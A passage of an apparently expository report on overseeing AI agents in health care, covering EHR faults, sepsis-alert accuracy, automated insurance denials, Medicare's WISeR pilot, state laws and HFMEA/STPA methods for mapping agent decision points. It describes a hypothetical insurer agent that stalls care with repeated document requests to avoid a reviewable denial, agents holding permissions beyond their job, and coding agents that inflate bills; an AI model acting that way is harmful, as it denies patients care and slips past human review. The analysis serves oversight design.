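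The faults went undetected for more than two years. The VA could not tell whose data were wrong, so it considered every patient with a prescription or allergy recorded at a site using the new record system to be at risk, about 250,000 people. It did not know how many, if any, had been harmed, and it had not notified them, so they could not ask for their data to be checked. Before launch, testers had confirmed that the data were transmitted, but not that they were still accurate when clinicians at the other hospitals opened them.

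Most cancelled appointments are a nuisance, but failing to rebook one can be dangerous for a high-risk patient. At a VA clinic in Columbus, Ohio, the new electronic health record failed to send cancelled and missed appointments to the queue that prompts staff to rebook them. One patient with a history of suicide attempts and inhalant use missed a mental health appointment. Staff called twice that day and sent a letter, but did not make the three calls on separate days that the VA requires. The patient died of an accidental inhalant overdose six weeks later, eight days before anyone reported the fault. Investigators from the VA Office of Inspector General concluded in *Scheduling Error of the New Electronic Health Record* (2024) that the lack of contact may have contributed to the death. They also criticized the clinical care, so the software was not the only cause.

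The worst credible harm from a rebooking queue is catastrophic, but the queue could easily have counted as low-risk under the approach that Manatt reported, in which back-office tools get lighter scrutiny.

### The sepsis alert that stays silent

The two errors a sepsis alert can make have very different stakes. A false alarm takes a few minutes of a nurse's time, and the nurse usually discovers the error at the bedside. If the alert misses a patient with sepsis, the patient loses treatment time that can't be recovered. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. Staff will notice that the patient is getting worse, but they may never learn that the software should have warned them, and the family almost certainly won't. Leaders should therefore rate the two errors separately.

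Epic's sepsis model shows how long silent errors can go on. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021, outside researchers found that it caught 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alerts were correct, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. Its AUC was 0.63. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, so random guessing would give 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across several outside tests.

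In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can tune on its own records. According to Epic, 95 health-care organizations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, but more than 100 organizations still used the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) quote these figures in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. The new version performed better than the old one at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92.

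The new version can still miss sepsis cases. To compare sites, the researchers set the alert threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of cases. At that setting, it would miss the other 40%, or nearly 3,000 of the 7,401 cases in the study. The threshold needed to catch 60% ranged from a score of 14 at the University of Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases, and the wrong setting would have applied to every patient.

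Lowering the alert threshold would miss fewer patients but add false alarms, and even at the threshold the researchers used, 74% to 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. The study also counted only patients who eventually got cultures and antibiotics, so it left out those whose sepsis nobody treated, for whom an alert might have mattered most.

### What recent guidance recommends

Researchers, AI developers and government institutes met in Singapore in May 2026 and set out ten principles for managing agents. Because people cannot approve every step in a long chain of actions, the principle on human oversight recommends that they make decisions at defined points, chosen according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Singapore's own framework for agents is more specific, calling for human approval at significant checkpoints and listing four triggers: high-stakes decisions,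 irreversible actions, unusual behavior by the agent, and limits that users have set.

Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, match the kind of oversight to the level of risk. They recommend that people monitor the system in low-risk work and step in when something looks wrong, and that a person be actively involved in medium- and high-risk decisions. They acknowledge that this involvement can cause delay in an emergency. A sepsis alert is high-stakes, for example, but requiring a doctor to approve it first would lose the time it is meant to save.

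These recommendations rest on expert judgment, and none is backed by a trial showing that matching oversight this way reduces harm. They also include little about how long an error takes to discover. A leader who looked only for severe or irreversible actions could easily miss the VA's lost orders, since each was simple to re-enter once someone knew it was missing.

### When the stakes depend on the patient

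A clinician might object that no type of decision has a fixed rating, because the same error can be trivial for one patient and fatal for another. The VA's lost orders support this. One was for compression stockings, and the patient later needed urgent care for swelling. Another was for psychiatric follow-up. That patient, who was homeless and at risk of suicide, later called a crisis line with a plan to die and was hospitalized. A leader at one VA facility told investigators that staff could judge an order's urgency only by reviewing the patient's chart.

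A leader still has to decide where to put reviewers before knowing which patients will come, so a practical method is to rate each type of decision by the worst credible harm among the patients it will reach, then split the type wherever a reliable fact in the record changes the rating. A lost order for psychiatric follow-up would then get a different rating from a lost order for stockings. To avoid rating every decision catastrophic, the leader can ask staff whether they remember a patient from the past year whom the error could realistically have harmed that badly. Staff will miss rare cases, so the leader should also check incident reports.

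The split is only as reliable as the fact it is based on. The Columbus patient had once been flagged as at high risk of suicide, but staff had removed the flag about a year before the missed appointment, and the patient screened negative at the last two visits. A rule that gave extra protection only to flagged patients would have missed this patient. When the record is incomplete or out of date, the higher rating is safer.

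Letting the agent judge which patients are high-stakes is even riskier. In *LiveMedBench*, 35% to 48% of the analyzed models' errors came from neglecting a case's context or failing to integrate it, and another 22% to 32% came from applying guidelines too generally. The models mostly had the medical knowledge but struggled to adapt it to patients with other illnesses or with reasons to avoid a drug. These are often the patients a mistake would harm most.

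## Financial decisions that determine care

Health systems often check administrative agents less closely than clinical ones. The usual argument for this relies on three assumptions that are true of only some decisions: administrative errors cost only money, anyone who loses out can appeal, and a person signs off on the serious decisions. They are true when an agent puts the wrong address on the hip patient's bill, which a clerk can correct. But all three may be false for an insurer's decision about her rehabilitation stay.

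### When a refusal to pay withholds care

If an insurer refuses in advance to cover a treatment, the patient often goes without it, because few people can pay for it themselves. The hip patient could pay for rehabilitation herself, go home to stairs she cannot climb, or stay in a hospital bed while the hospital appeals. In the American Medical Association's 2024 survey on prior authorization, 29% of physicians said it had led to a serious adverse event for a patient in their care. Physicians dislike prior authorization and were answering from memory, so this is not a measured rate of harm, but it suggests that these decisions put patients' health at risk as well as money.

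The dispute over nH Predict concerns patients much like her. naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, used this software to estimate how many days of nursing-home or rehabilitation care a patient would need after leaving the hospital, by comparing the patient with past patients. In 2023, reporters at the health news site STAT found that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the predicted length, and later within 1%. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Staff held to that target can hardly depart from the estimate, so in practice the software determines the day coverage ends.

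The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. One patient, Gene Lokken, was 91 and had broken a leg and an ankle. According to the complaint, his Medicare Advantage plan stopped paying after 19 days of therapy, and his family then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for about a year. The families also claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, but that figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. People probably appeal the denials they have the best chance of overturning, so the error rate among all denials could be much lower.

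UnitedHealth says that the tool does not make coverage decisions and only helps staff and families plan care. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because Medicare law overrides them. The two remaining claims, for breach of contract and breach of good faith, rest on UnitedHealth's statements that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The case then moved to discovery, where each side has to hand over documents. The judge did not rule on how much the software influenced the denials.

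A Senate subcommittee reported in October 2024 that UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans denied 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. The company was automating more of its reviews in those years, but the timing alone does not prove that automation caused the increase.

### How often people appeal

Few people appeal, but those who do often win. The figures below come from KFF, a health policy research group, and the inspector general of the federal health department. *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot*, from Becker's Payer Issues, also cites the inspector general's 75% figure.

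| Type of denial | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, prior authorization, 2024 (KFF) | About 11% | About 81% |
| Medicare Advantage, all denials, 2014 to 2016 (inspector general) | About 1% | 75% |
| Insurance bought on HealthCare.gov, in-network claims, 2023 (KFF) | Under 1% | 44% |

The Hertel Report's *Prior authorization troubles persist as WISeR model faces scrutiny* describes an analysis by a former health-care executive whose results fall in between. In the limited data she could find, people appealed 7% of denied claims and won two-thirds of those appeals.

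Medicare Advantage plans refused about 4.1 million requests in 2024. If people appealed 11% of these denials and won 81% of the appeals, about 91% of the denials stood. Many of those were presumably correct. The best evidence on how many denials are wrong is the inspector general's 2022 report, whose reviewers examined a random sample from 2019 and found that 13% of the refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. If the same share held in 2024, plans wrongly refused more than half a million requests.

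Even a successful appeal can come too late. A Medicare Advantage plan has 72 hours to decide an urgent appeal but up to 30 days for a standard one. If the hip patient's appeal succeeds in the fourth week, she will have been in a hospital bed or at home during the weeks when rehabilitation would have helped her most.

Before leaders rate a decision as lower-stakes because people can appeal it, they should therefore ask what share of those affected will appeal, and whether the answer will come in time to help them.

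### When a doctor signs without reading

Cigna's PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") system raises doubts about whether a person's sign-off is a meaningful check. The software checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna accepts the procedure. If it isn't, the claim goes to a company doctor to deny. In March 2023, the news organization ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

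Cigna's doctors spent about 100 hours in total on the 300,000 claims, or about 1.2 seconds per claim. Reading each file for five minutes would have taken 25,000 hours. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that the doctors did not open the files and could submit 50 denials in about ten seconds.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx only sorts claims by their codes, involves no AI, and covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. It also said that the review happens after treatment, so it doesn't deny anyone care, and that the system helps doctors get paid faster.

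PxDx is an autonomous decision point because its list decided these claims, and the doctor's signature was not a review. Cigna is right that PxDx applies a fixed rule, and a doctor may not need the whole chart to see that two codes don't match. But the codes may fail to match because the list is incomplete or the patient is unusual, and nobody can discover that in 1.2 seconds. A denial after treatment can't withhold that treatment, but it can leave the patient with the bill, and a patient who has had one such bill may skip the next test.

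Patients in California brought a class action over PxDx, and in March 2025 a federal judge let part of it go ahead. Leaders can apply the same test to their own systems without waiting for the outcome, by dividing the reviewers' logged hours by the number of decisions they signed.

### Medicare's WISeR model

The federal government is now running a large test of a similar arrangement. Traditional Medicare, the government-run alternative to Medicare Advantage, rarely required prior authorization until January 2026, when the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) introduced it for 13 services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The services include steroid injections for back pain and skin substitutes for wounds. CMS calls the program the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model, or WISeR, and plans to run it until the end of 2031.

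In each state, a technology company reviews the requests with the help of AI. A doctor can ask for approval before treating the patient, or treat first and have the company review the claim before payment. Either way, Medicare's ordinary claims contractor pays or denies the claim according to the company's decision, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, explains in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026).

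**Who reviews a denial.** Software can approve a request on its own, and CMS wants it to do so wherever possible. A clinician with relevant expertise must review every denial, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. The requesting doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with a clinician at the company.

Medicare pays its ordinary contractors for the cost of their reviews, but it pays WISeR companies a share of the spending they prevent. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, CMS calculates the payment for a refused request by starting with the average Medicare spending on that service in the region, then applying a discount, a payment rate and a quality adjustment. The company's share can reach 20% of the savings, according to *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026).

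Suppose Medicare spends an average of $1,000 on an injection and the company ends up with the full 20%. It would earn $200 for refusing the injection and nothing for approving it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reports that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%, based on CMS records it obtained through a lawsuit, so the company would still get at least $180 for the refusal.

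CMS has other safeguards. It pays the company only once per patient and service, however often the doctor resubmits, and the company bears the cost of each new review. The company loses its payment if a later resubmission or appeal succeeds. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment or expel a company for poor performance.

That last safeguard works only if someone contests the refusal. PYA's *Is WISeR Wise?* quotes CMS's original formula, which counts a refusal unless a resubmission is later approved or an appeal succeeds. The company therefore earns as much from a wrong refusal as from a right one if the patient gives up. Appealing is also hard, because the right of appeal applies only to denied claims. The doctor would first have to give the injection and bill for it, knowing that Medicare would refuse to pay.

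Researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota compared health records from the six WISeR states with records from the rest of the country. During the pilot's first six months, patients in the WISeR states received 15% fewer steroid injections than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services (Brown University School of Public Health, *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services*, 2026). The gap was widest in the first three months. The researchers cannot yet tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary.

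Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, notes that use of untargeted services did not change significantly, which suggests that the program caused the drop in low-value care. The counts include patients who are not on Medicare, so the drop among Medicare patients was probably larger.

Many patients have waited far longer than the three days CMS promised. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* describes letters CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March 2026. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. The Arizona company had sent no decision letters at all. It replied that its problems were technical and had not affected clinical review. At the University of Washington's hospitals, standard approvals that used to take three days took 15 to 20,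 according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI-powered prior authorizations for Medicare have greatly delayed care*. A broken portal can delay care by weeks even when every medical judgment is sound.

There is no reliable count of refusals. EFF says two companies refused over 20,000 requests in the first three months, while Terzo, using the same release of records, gives 5,944. EFF also found that Virtix Health, the company for Washington, refused more requests than it approved.

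Some refusals look like errors that a reviewer should have caught. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (KFF Health News, 2026) reports that Humata Health refused a spinal procedure because of numbness, although a radiologist in Oklahoma said he had documented four times that the patient had none. If his account is right, a clinician approved a refusal that the patient's file contradicted. Doctors suspect that AI invented the detail, but Humata's chief executive says he hasn't heard of any such cases.

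WISeR was still running in early December 2026. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. A House committee approved a spending bill that would have cut off its funding, but the bill stalled. Temporary government funding expires on December 11, which gives opponents another chance. CMS itself postponed two of the model's services in April, including deep brain stimulation, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*.

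### The insurers' case for automation

Insurers have a strong argument for automating approvals. Medicare Advantage plans approved about 92% of the requests they decided in 2024. If every request waits three days for a nurse to review it, about 92 of every 100 patients wait three days for an approval. Software that recognizes the clear cases could approve them in seconds and leave nurses more time for the rest. Humata's chief executive says its system gives an "immediate yes" in 88% of the cases where the clinical data support approval. This figure comes from the vendor and excludes requests with incomplete records, but even half that rate would spare many patients a wait.

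Insurers have also promised the government real-time approvals for most requests by 2027, but they may be late. In *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline*, Heath (2026) reports that few insurers are ready to switch on the electronic connections that CMS requires by January 1, because most are struggling to link their computer systems and change their workflows.

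Refusing to pay for a treatment sometimes protects the patient as well as the budget. Medicare's spending on skin substitutes rose by nearly 700% over two years, which led the inspector general to warn of fraud and waste. An unnecessary spinal operation can cause infection or bleeding, and an appeal cannot undo the operation. So approvals can also do harm, although the doctor who requested the treatment has at least examined the patient.

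When software wrongly approves a payment, the insurer bears most of the cost and has the data and the motive to find the error. A wrong refusal harms the patient, who may not know that anything went wrong. Innovaccer, the WISeR company for Ohio, relied on this difference when its software was not ready for the launch, and told CMS that it would approve every request until the software worked. Refusing every request would have been unacceptable, while approving them all would leave Ohio's patients roughly where they had been the year before.

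### Software may approve, but a person must deny

Several laws now build on this difference. Though their wording varies, they let software approve care but require a qualified person to make an adverse determination, meaning an insurer's decision that care is not medically necessary or not covered.

| Rule | In force | Limit on software |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rules | 2024 | Software may assist, but the plan must consider the individual patient, and a physician or other suitable professional must review any denial for medical necessity |
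| California SB 1120 | January 2025 | Software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity |
| Texas SB 815 | September 2025 | Software may not make an adverse determination, "wholly or partly" |
| Maryland HB 820 | October 2025 | Software may not deny, delay or modify care |
| Nebraska LB 77 | January 2026 | Software may not be the sole basis for denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity |
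| Arizona HB 2175 | July 2026 | A medical director must review each medical necessity denial individually and use independent judgment |

Small differences in the wording of these laws matter a good deal. Suppose software recommends refusing the hip patient's rehabilitation and a doctor agrees after reading her file. Nebraska's law would allow this, because the software was not the only basis for the refusal. The Texas law is harder to apply, because a recommendation that the doctor follows could count as partly making the decision. That law permits software for "administrative support", but it may be unclear whether drafting a refusal qualifies. Arizona's law comes closest to addressing PxDx, because it specifies both what the doctor has to do and who has to sign.

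In February 2024 guidance that covers tools like nH Predict, CMS said that a Medicare Advantage plan cannot end coverage of a nursing-home stay only because an algorithm predicted how long the stay would last. The plan must reassess the patient first.

Older federal law limits the reach of the state laws. States generally cannot regulate the coverage decisions of Medicare Advantage plans, so the hip patient would depend on the federal rules wherever she lived. Another federal law, ERISA, shields health plans from state insurance rules when employers pay their workers' medical costs themselves. Such plans cover most Americans with insurance through work. WISeR also falls outside state law. Artificer Health's blog post *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox* points out that Washington, Texas and Arizona restrict denials by AI alone, yet WISeR operates in all three.

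The federal government could also override state AI laws more broadly. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so an insurer should keep complying unless a court or Congress sets the statute aside.

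### An agent that never denies

Suppose an insurer's agent can only approve a request or ask for more documents. It can't deny a request, so it seems to satisfy the rule. On Monday it asks for the hip patient's physical therapy notes. On Thursday it asks for her X-ray, which the hospital sent with the original request. The following week it asks for a newer note from the surgeon. The hospital needs the bed, so the case manager gives up and sends her home. Nobody made an adverse determination, so no doctor read her file and she has no denial to appeal.

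Parts of this already happen, though software may or may not be the cause. An insurance supervisor at an Oklahoma radiology practice told KFF Health News that WISeR reviewers ask for images that are already in the file. Thirty-one House Democrats wrote to CMS to ask how many requests the companies had dismissed, as distinct from refused (Office of Rep. DelBene, 2026).

The laws differ on whether they would apply to this agent. California and Maryland prohibit software from delaying care, so repeated requests for documents could break the law even if the insurer eventually approves the stay. The Texas law covers only adverse determinations, and a request for an X-ray isn't one. Deadlines help more. Since January 2026, a Medicare Advantage plan has had seven days to answer a standard request, but it can sometimes take 14 more, so the agent could still keep the hip patient waiting for three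 weeks. A missed deadline counts as a denial, which the patient can appeal.

Asking for a document counts as an autonomous decision point, because the agent could instead have approved the request or passed it to a person. An insurer could let the agent ask only once, after searching the documents already on file, and have it send the case to a nurse or doctor if it still cannot approve the request. The insurer should also track how many requests end without any decision, because the denial rate does not include them.

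### Agents that code, appeal and collect

The laws on coverage denials do not apply to a hospital's own billing department, which makes decisions of its own about who pays.

An agent that assigns billing codes and submits the claim determines how much the insurer pays and often how much the patient owes. If the codes are too low, the hospital loses money without noticing. If they are too high and the insurer is Medicare, the hospital may be liable under the False Claims Act, which covers anyone who bills the government falsely, either knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. The Act does not cover honest mistakes, but a hospital that ignored signs of overbilling by its agent would have trouble arguing that it had made one.

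The penalties grow with the number of claims, so repeated errors are especially expensive. If an agent adds an unsupported complication to 400 Medicare claims and Medicare overpays the hospital by $500 on each, the total overpayment is $200,000. The law allows triple damages, or $600,000, plus a penalty of at least $14,308 per claim at 2025 rates, which adds about $5.7 million. A hospital that finds the error itself generally has 60 days after identifying the overpayment to return the money, with extra time for an investigation.

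Some evidence suggests that AI raises the level of coding. *Policy brief: ambient AI scribes and the coding arms race* (2025), in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*, discusses software that writes notes from recordings of visits. Riverside Health in Virginia, which adopted such software, reported an 11% rise in physicians' billable work and 14% more of the diagnoses that raise Medicare Advantage payments. These figures do not prove overbilling, because doctors often leave conditions they have treated out of their notes, and a fuller note may be more accurate.

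Insurers and prosecutors have reason to look closely at diagnosis coding because of the money at stake. Congress's Medicare advisory commission estimated that more intensive coding would raise payments to Medicare Advantage plans by about $40 billion in 2025, for reasons that go well beyond AI. In January 2026, affiliates of Kaiser Permanente agreed to pay $556 million, without admitting liability, over allegations that they had pressed doctors to add diagnoses to patients' records after visits. The case did not concern an AI agent, but an agent that searches old charts for diagnoses to add could do the same thing much faster. An unsupported diagnosis also stays in the patient's record, where another doctor may act on it.

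A hospital can check whether a coding agent favors codes that raise the payment by having coders review a random sample of the claims where the agent's codes differ from a human coder's. If the agent's errors are random, some should raise the payment and others should lower it. If nearly all of them raise it, someone should find out what the hospital or vendor has rewarded the agent for.

**Appeals.** Hospitals have good reason to automate appeals. CommonSpirit Health, a large hospital chain, told reporters that its initial prior authorization denials amount to $3 billion in billed charges, according to The Hertel Report, although hospitals rarely collect the full charge. Having an agent draft appeals carries limited risk if a specialist checks each draft's claims against the chart. The agent's decisions are less visible when it chooses which denials to appeal. If it drops everything under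 $500, the hospital may save money overall, but a patient who owes $450 after a denial loses the hospital's help. The agent should at least tell the patient and explain how to appeal without the hospital. If the patient is still waiting for treatment because of the denial, a person should decide whether to appeal, whatever the amount.

**Financial assistance and collections.** Nonprofit hospitals in the United States must have a policy on free or discounted care. Before they sue a patient or report a debt to a credit bureau, they must wait at least 120 days after the first bill and make reasonable efforts to find out whether the patient qualifies. Software can estimate eligibility from credit and address data, which helps patients who never apply, but it can also miss someone who lost a job last month. In 2024 the hospital chain Providence agreed to refund or forgive $157.8 million for more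 than 99,000 patients in Washington State, after the state accused it of pursuing people who qualified for assistance. AI agents were not the cause, but the case shows how many patients one collections process can affect.

The rule for insurers would work well here too. An agent could grant a discount on its own, since a mistaken approval costs the hospital a limited sum. A person should review the case before the hospital refuses assistance, and again before it sues or reports the debt. The agent could send ordinary reminders without review, as long as it stops and refers the case to a person when a patient replies that they cannot pay.

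## How to find the decision points in a workflow

A hospital can find most of an agent's decision points before the agent handles a live case. The work takes six steps:

1. Draw the workflow as staff really run it.
2. List every system the agent can write to and every message it can send.
3. For each item on the list, ask what else could have happened to the case and who would have authorized it.
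4. Look for hidden decisions, such as cases the agent leaves alone.
5. Record each decision in a decision register, a table that lists its stakes, safeguards and accountable owner.
6. Compare the register with logs from shadow mode, a trial in which the agent works on real cases but nobody carries out its decisions.

The procedure follows from an argument that Roberts and Kowalczyk make for the EHR Association, a trade group of companies that sell electronic health record systems. They argue that once software acts, a hospital has to govern the pathway as well as check whether the answers are right. The pathway covers which tools the agent can call, which systems it can write to, what must be true before each action, and when it must hand over to a person. For example, an agent might win approval for the hip patient's rehabilitation stay by attaching another patient's therapy note. No hospital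 would accept that, even though everybody wanted the approval.

The example below is a hospital agent that handles prior authorization from the doctor's order to the appeal. Roberts and Kowalczyk use the same workflow as a test case and consider such workflows sensible early targets for agents, partly because many of the actions are reversible. Although a typing error in a form can be corrected, the days a patient spends waiting can't be recovered.

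### Draw the workflow as staff run it

The written procedure for prior authorization usually leaves out some of what clerks know and do. It says that a clerk checks the insurer's criteria, fills in a form and sends it. But the clerk may also know that one surgeon forgets to sign notes, or may phone a nurse whenever a request looks urgent. Such knowledge and habits are often safeguards, and an agent won't have them unless someone writes them down.

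Many hospitals already know a way to draw such a diagram. *Using Health Care Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (DeRosier, Stalhandske and colleagues, 2002) describes the method of the VA's patient-safety center. A team numbers the main steps, letters the smaller steps inside each one, then visits the worksite to check the diagram against what people do. VA teams generally have six to ten members. At least one knows the process well, and the paper recommends including someone who doesn't, because outsiders question practices that insiders take for granted. For an agent, the team also needs someone who can read the agent's technical permissions.

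DeRosier and colleagues advise teams to narrow the topic. One hospital that set out to review all its medication dispensing found the task monumental. Their example analysis of a prostate cancer blood test covers only what happens to the blood sample inside the laboratory, and leaves out ordering the test and reporting the result to the doctor.

Studying only some steps of a workflow is risky with an agent, because many of its decisions come at the handoffs between steps. In Spokane, VA orders disappeared at a handoff, between the clinician's screen and the department that should have carried them out. A team can instead keep the work manageable by choosing one type of case, such as rehabilitation requests to one insurer, and following it from the order to the final outcome.

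### List what the agent can change and whom it can tell

Next, the team lists every place where the agent can create, change or delete something, and everyone it can message. The team should build this list from the agent's user accounts and the tools it can call, because a sales demonstration only shows what the agent normally does. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* puts agents that write to the medication list, the order queue or the problem list (the chart's list of diagnoses) at the far end of its scale of autonomy, because these are authoritative records.

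For the prior-authorization agent, the list might look like this:

- **Insurer's website:** open, change or withdraw a request, and upload records
- **Patient's chart:** mark an order as authorized, and add a note
- **Scheduling system:** hold or release an appointment
- **Staff work queue:** create a task, and close one
- **Messages:** write to the patient, the ordering doctor or the insurer

An agent often has more permissions than its job requires. If the IT department gives it a copy of a clerk's account, it may be able to cancel appointments, even if the vendor says it never will. The team should either list cancellation as a decision point or have IT remove the permission. Removing it is better because it leaves no decision to review.

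### Ask what else could have happened

For each step on the list, the team asks what else could have happened to the case and who would have approved the action. It keeps the steps where the agent chooses between outcomes and nobody approves the choice beforehand.

Asking what else the agent could do can reveal a decision in a step that looks mechanical, such as copying an insurer's answer into an order's status. If the insurer approves only seven days of a fourteen-day stay, the agent has to choose between "authorized" and "not authorized" because the system has no third option. If it picks "authorized", the rehabilitation facility may plan for fourteen days.

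Asking who would have authorized an action often reveals someone who approved it unofficially, such as the nurse whom the clerk used to phone. Sometimes nobody approved it. For example, clerks may have spent years choosing which notes to attach without a nurse checking their choices. The hospital should still list the decision, because an agent can repeat the same mistake in every request.

A list of actions does not include the times when the agent does nothing, so the team also has to ask when the agent might fail to take each action. Engineers have developed two methods that make this more systematic.

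### Working through the steps with HFMEA

Healthcare Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (HFMEA) is the VA's version of a method that manufacturers have used for decades. The original method scores each failure from one to ten on severity, likelihood and how hard it is to detect. When VA staff tried it on health care, nearly every failure got a ten for severity, because almost any failure could injure someone.

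With HFMEA, a team takes each small step and lists its failure modes, the ways it could fail to do its job. The team rates severity from 1 (minor) to 4 (catastrophic) and probability from 1 (remote, or once in 5 to 30 years) to 4 (frequent, or several times a year). Multiplying the two gives a hazard score between 1 and 16. The team then works through a decision tree:

1. Is the score 8 or higher? If not, would a failure at this step alone bring down the process or cause harm? If the answer to both is no, stop.
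2. Does an effective control already exist? If so, stop.
3. Is the failure so obvious that someone would notice it before it did any harm? If so, stop.
4. Otherwise, list the causes, choose a remedy for each, and make one person responsible for it.

The team writes down its reason each time it stops analyzing a failure. In the blood test example, "order not received by lab" scores only 4, because the harm is moderate and the failure is uncommon. The team still continues the analysis, because the whole test depends on that step and the step has no safeguard.

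DeRosier and colleagues are strict about what counts as an effective control. Staff who identify a gas cylinder by its color can get it wrong in poor light or when the paint is chipped, but connectors with pins that fit only the right gas prevent the mistake. By the same standard, software that stops the agent from closing an urgent case is closer to an effective control than a policy that clerks should watch the agent's queue.

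The probability scale works less well for agents. If a hospital sends 10,000 requests a year and a failure affects one in 2,000, that failure happens five times a year, which counts as "frequent" and gets a 4. At this volume most failures worth listing will get a 4, so any with moderate harm or worse will score at least 8. The score then hardly separates them, and the team has to rely on the questions about controls and obviousness.

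### Questioning each action with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examines who controls what in a system. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) describes four stages. A team defines the losses it wants to prevent, diagrams the people and machines that give instructions and receive feedback, identifies the actions that could be unsafe, and works out how each could happen. A hospital can count a wrongful bill as a loss, as well as an injury.

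The same action can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of an airliner's automatic brakes, which should engage during landing but not during takeoff. It lists four ways an action can be unsafe, and a team looks for situations that fit each one. The table applies the four ways to two of the prior-authorization agent's actions.

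| How the action could be unsafe | Sending the request | Keeping the patient informed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent does not take it | It holds an urgent request because a therapist's note is missing | It sends nothing after a denial, so she doesn't know she can appeal |
| The agent takes it wrongly, or when it should not | It requests a stay that the surgeon has cancelled | It tells her the stay is approved when the insurer has only received the request |
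| The agent takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order | It sends the request before the surgeon's note is in the chart | It tells her about a denial before anyone can explain her options |
| The agent stops too soon or continues too long | Does not apply, because sending is a single act | It stops sending updates while her appeal is still open |

The team then looks for causes, which can include a wrong or incomplete picture of the process, missing or late feedback, and two controllers that act against each other (Thomas, 2025, *Developing STPA Scenarios*). The agent might take "received" on the insurer's website to mean "under review" when the insurer has set the request aside as incomplete. Or a clerk who doesn't know that the agent has filed a request might file another, which the insurer rejects as a duplicate. Wrong feedback also contributed to the trouble in Spokane.

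### What each method finds and misses

HFMEA suits hospitals because many patient-safety staff already know it and it helps a team decide what to fix first. However, a team that checks one step at a time can miss harm that arises even when every step works. For example, the agent might wait for a therapy assessment before it sends the rehabilitation request, while the therapy department schedules assessments only after the insurer has approved the stay. Neither would have failed at its own task, but the patient could wait indefinitely. A team using STPA is more likely to notice this problem because it diagrams both the agent and the department and asks what information each needs from the other.

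STPA can produce a long list of unsafe actions but has no score for ranking them, so the team still has to decide where to begin. The method is also less familiar in hospitals, so staff will probably need training.

Few studies directly compare the two methods in health care. Sulaman and colleagues (2019) applied both STPA and the manufacturers' version of failure mode analysis to the same collision avoidance system for cars, with broadly similar results. Researchers have begun to apply STPA to AI systems, but an analysis on paper can only show that the method is usable, not that it prevents harm.

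There is evidence that any one team will miss many possible failures. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2009) asked two teams in the same English hospital trust to apply failure mode analysis to the use of the same two antibiotics. The teams drew similar diagrams, but only 17% of the failures they identified appeared on both lists.

A sensible compromise is to use STPA's four questions to build the list and HFMEA's decision tree to sort it. Two small groups should each build a list separately and then compare them. They can use the overlap to estimate roughly how many decision points both groups missed, with a method ecologists use to count animals. If each group finds 20 decision points and 15 are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 20 ÷ 15, or about 27. Together the groups have found 25, which leaves an estimated two missing. The true number is probably higher, because decisions that are hard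 for one group to see are often hard for the other too.

A full analysis takes a lot of staff time. The VA's timeline has five meetings before scoring is properly under way, and several more after. A hospital with dozens of agents could reserve the full analysis for those that can write to a patient's chart or bill, or contact an insurer, and have two people spend an afternoon on each of the others.

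### The register for a prior-authorization agent

The illustrative entries in the register below describe the agent as a vendor might propose to install it. The stakes column gives the worst credible severity of an error and what makes the error hard to catch or undo. A physician adviser is a doctor who helps the hospital deal with insurers' coverage rules, and patient access is the department that registers and schedules patients.

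| Decision | Alternatives | Autonomy level and limits | Stakes | Existing safeguard | Owner |
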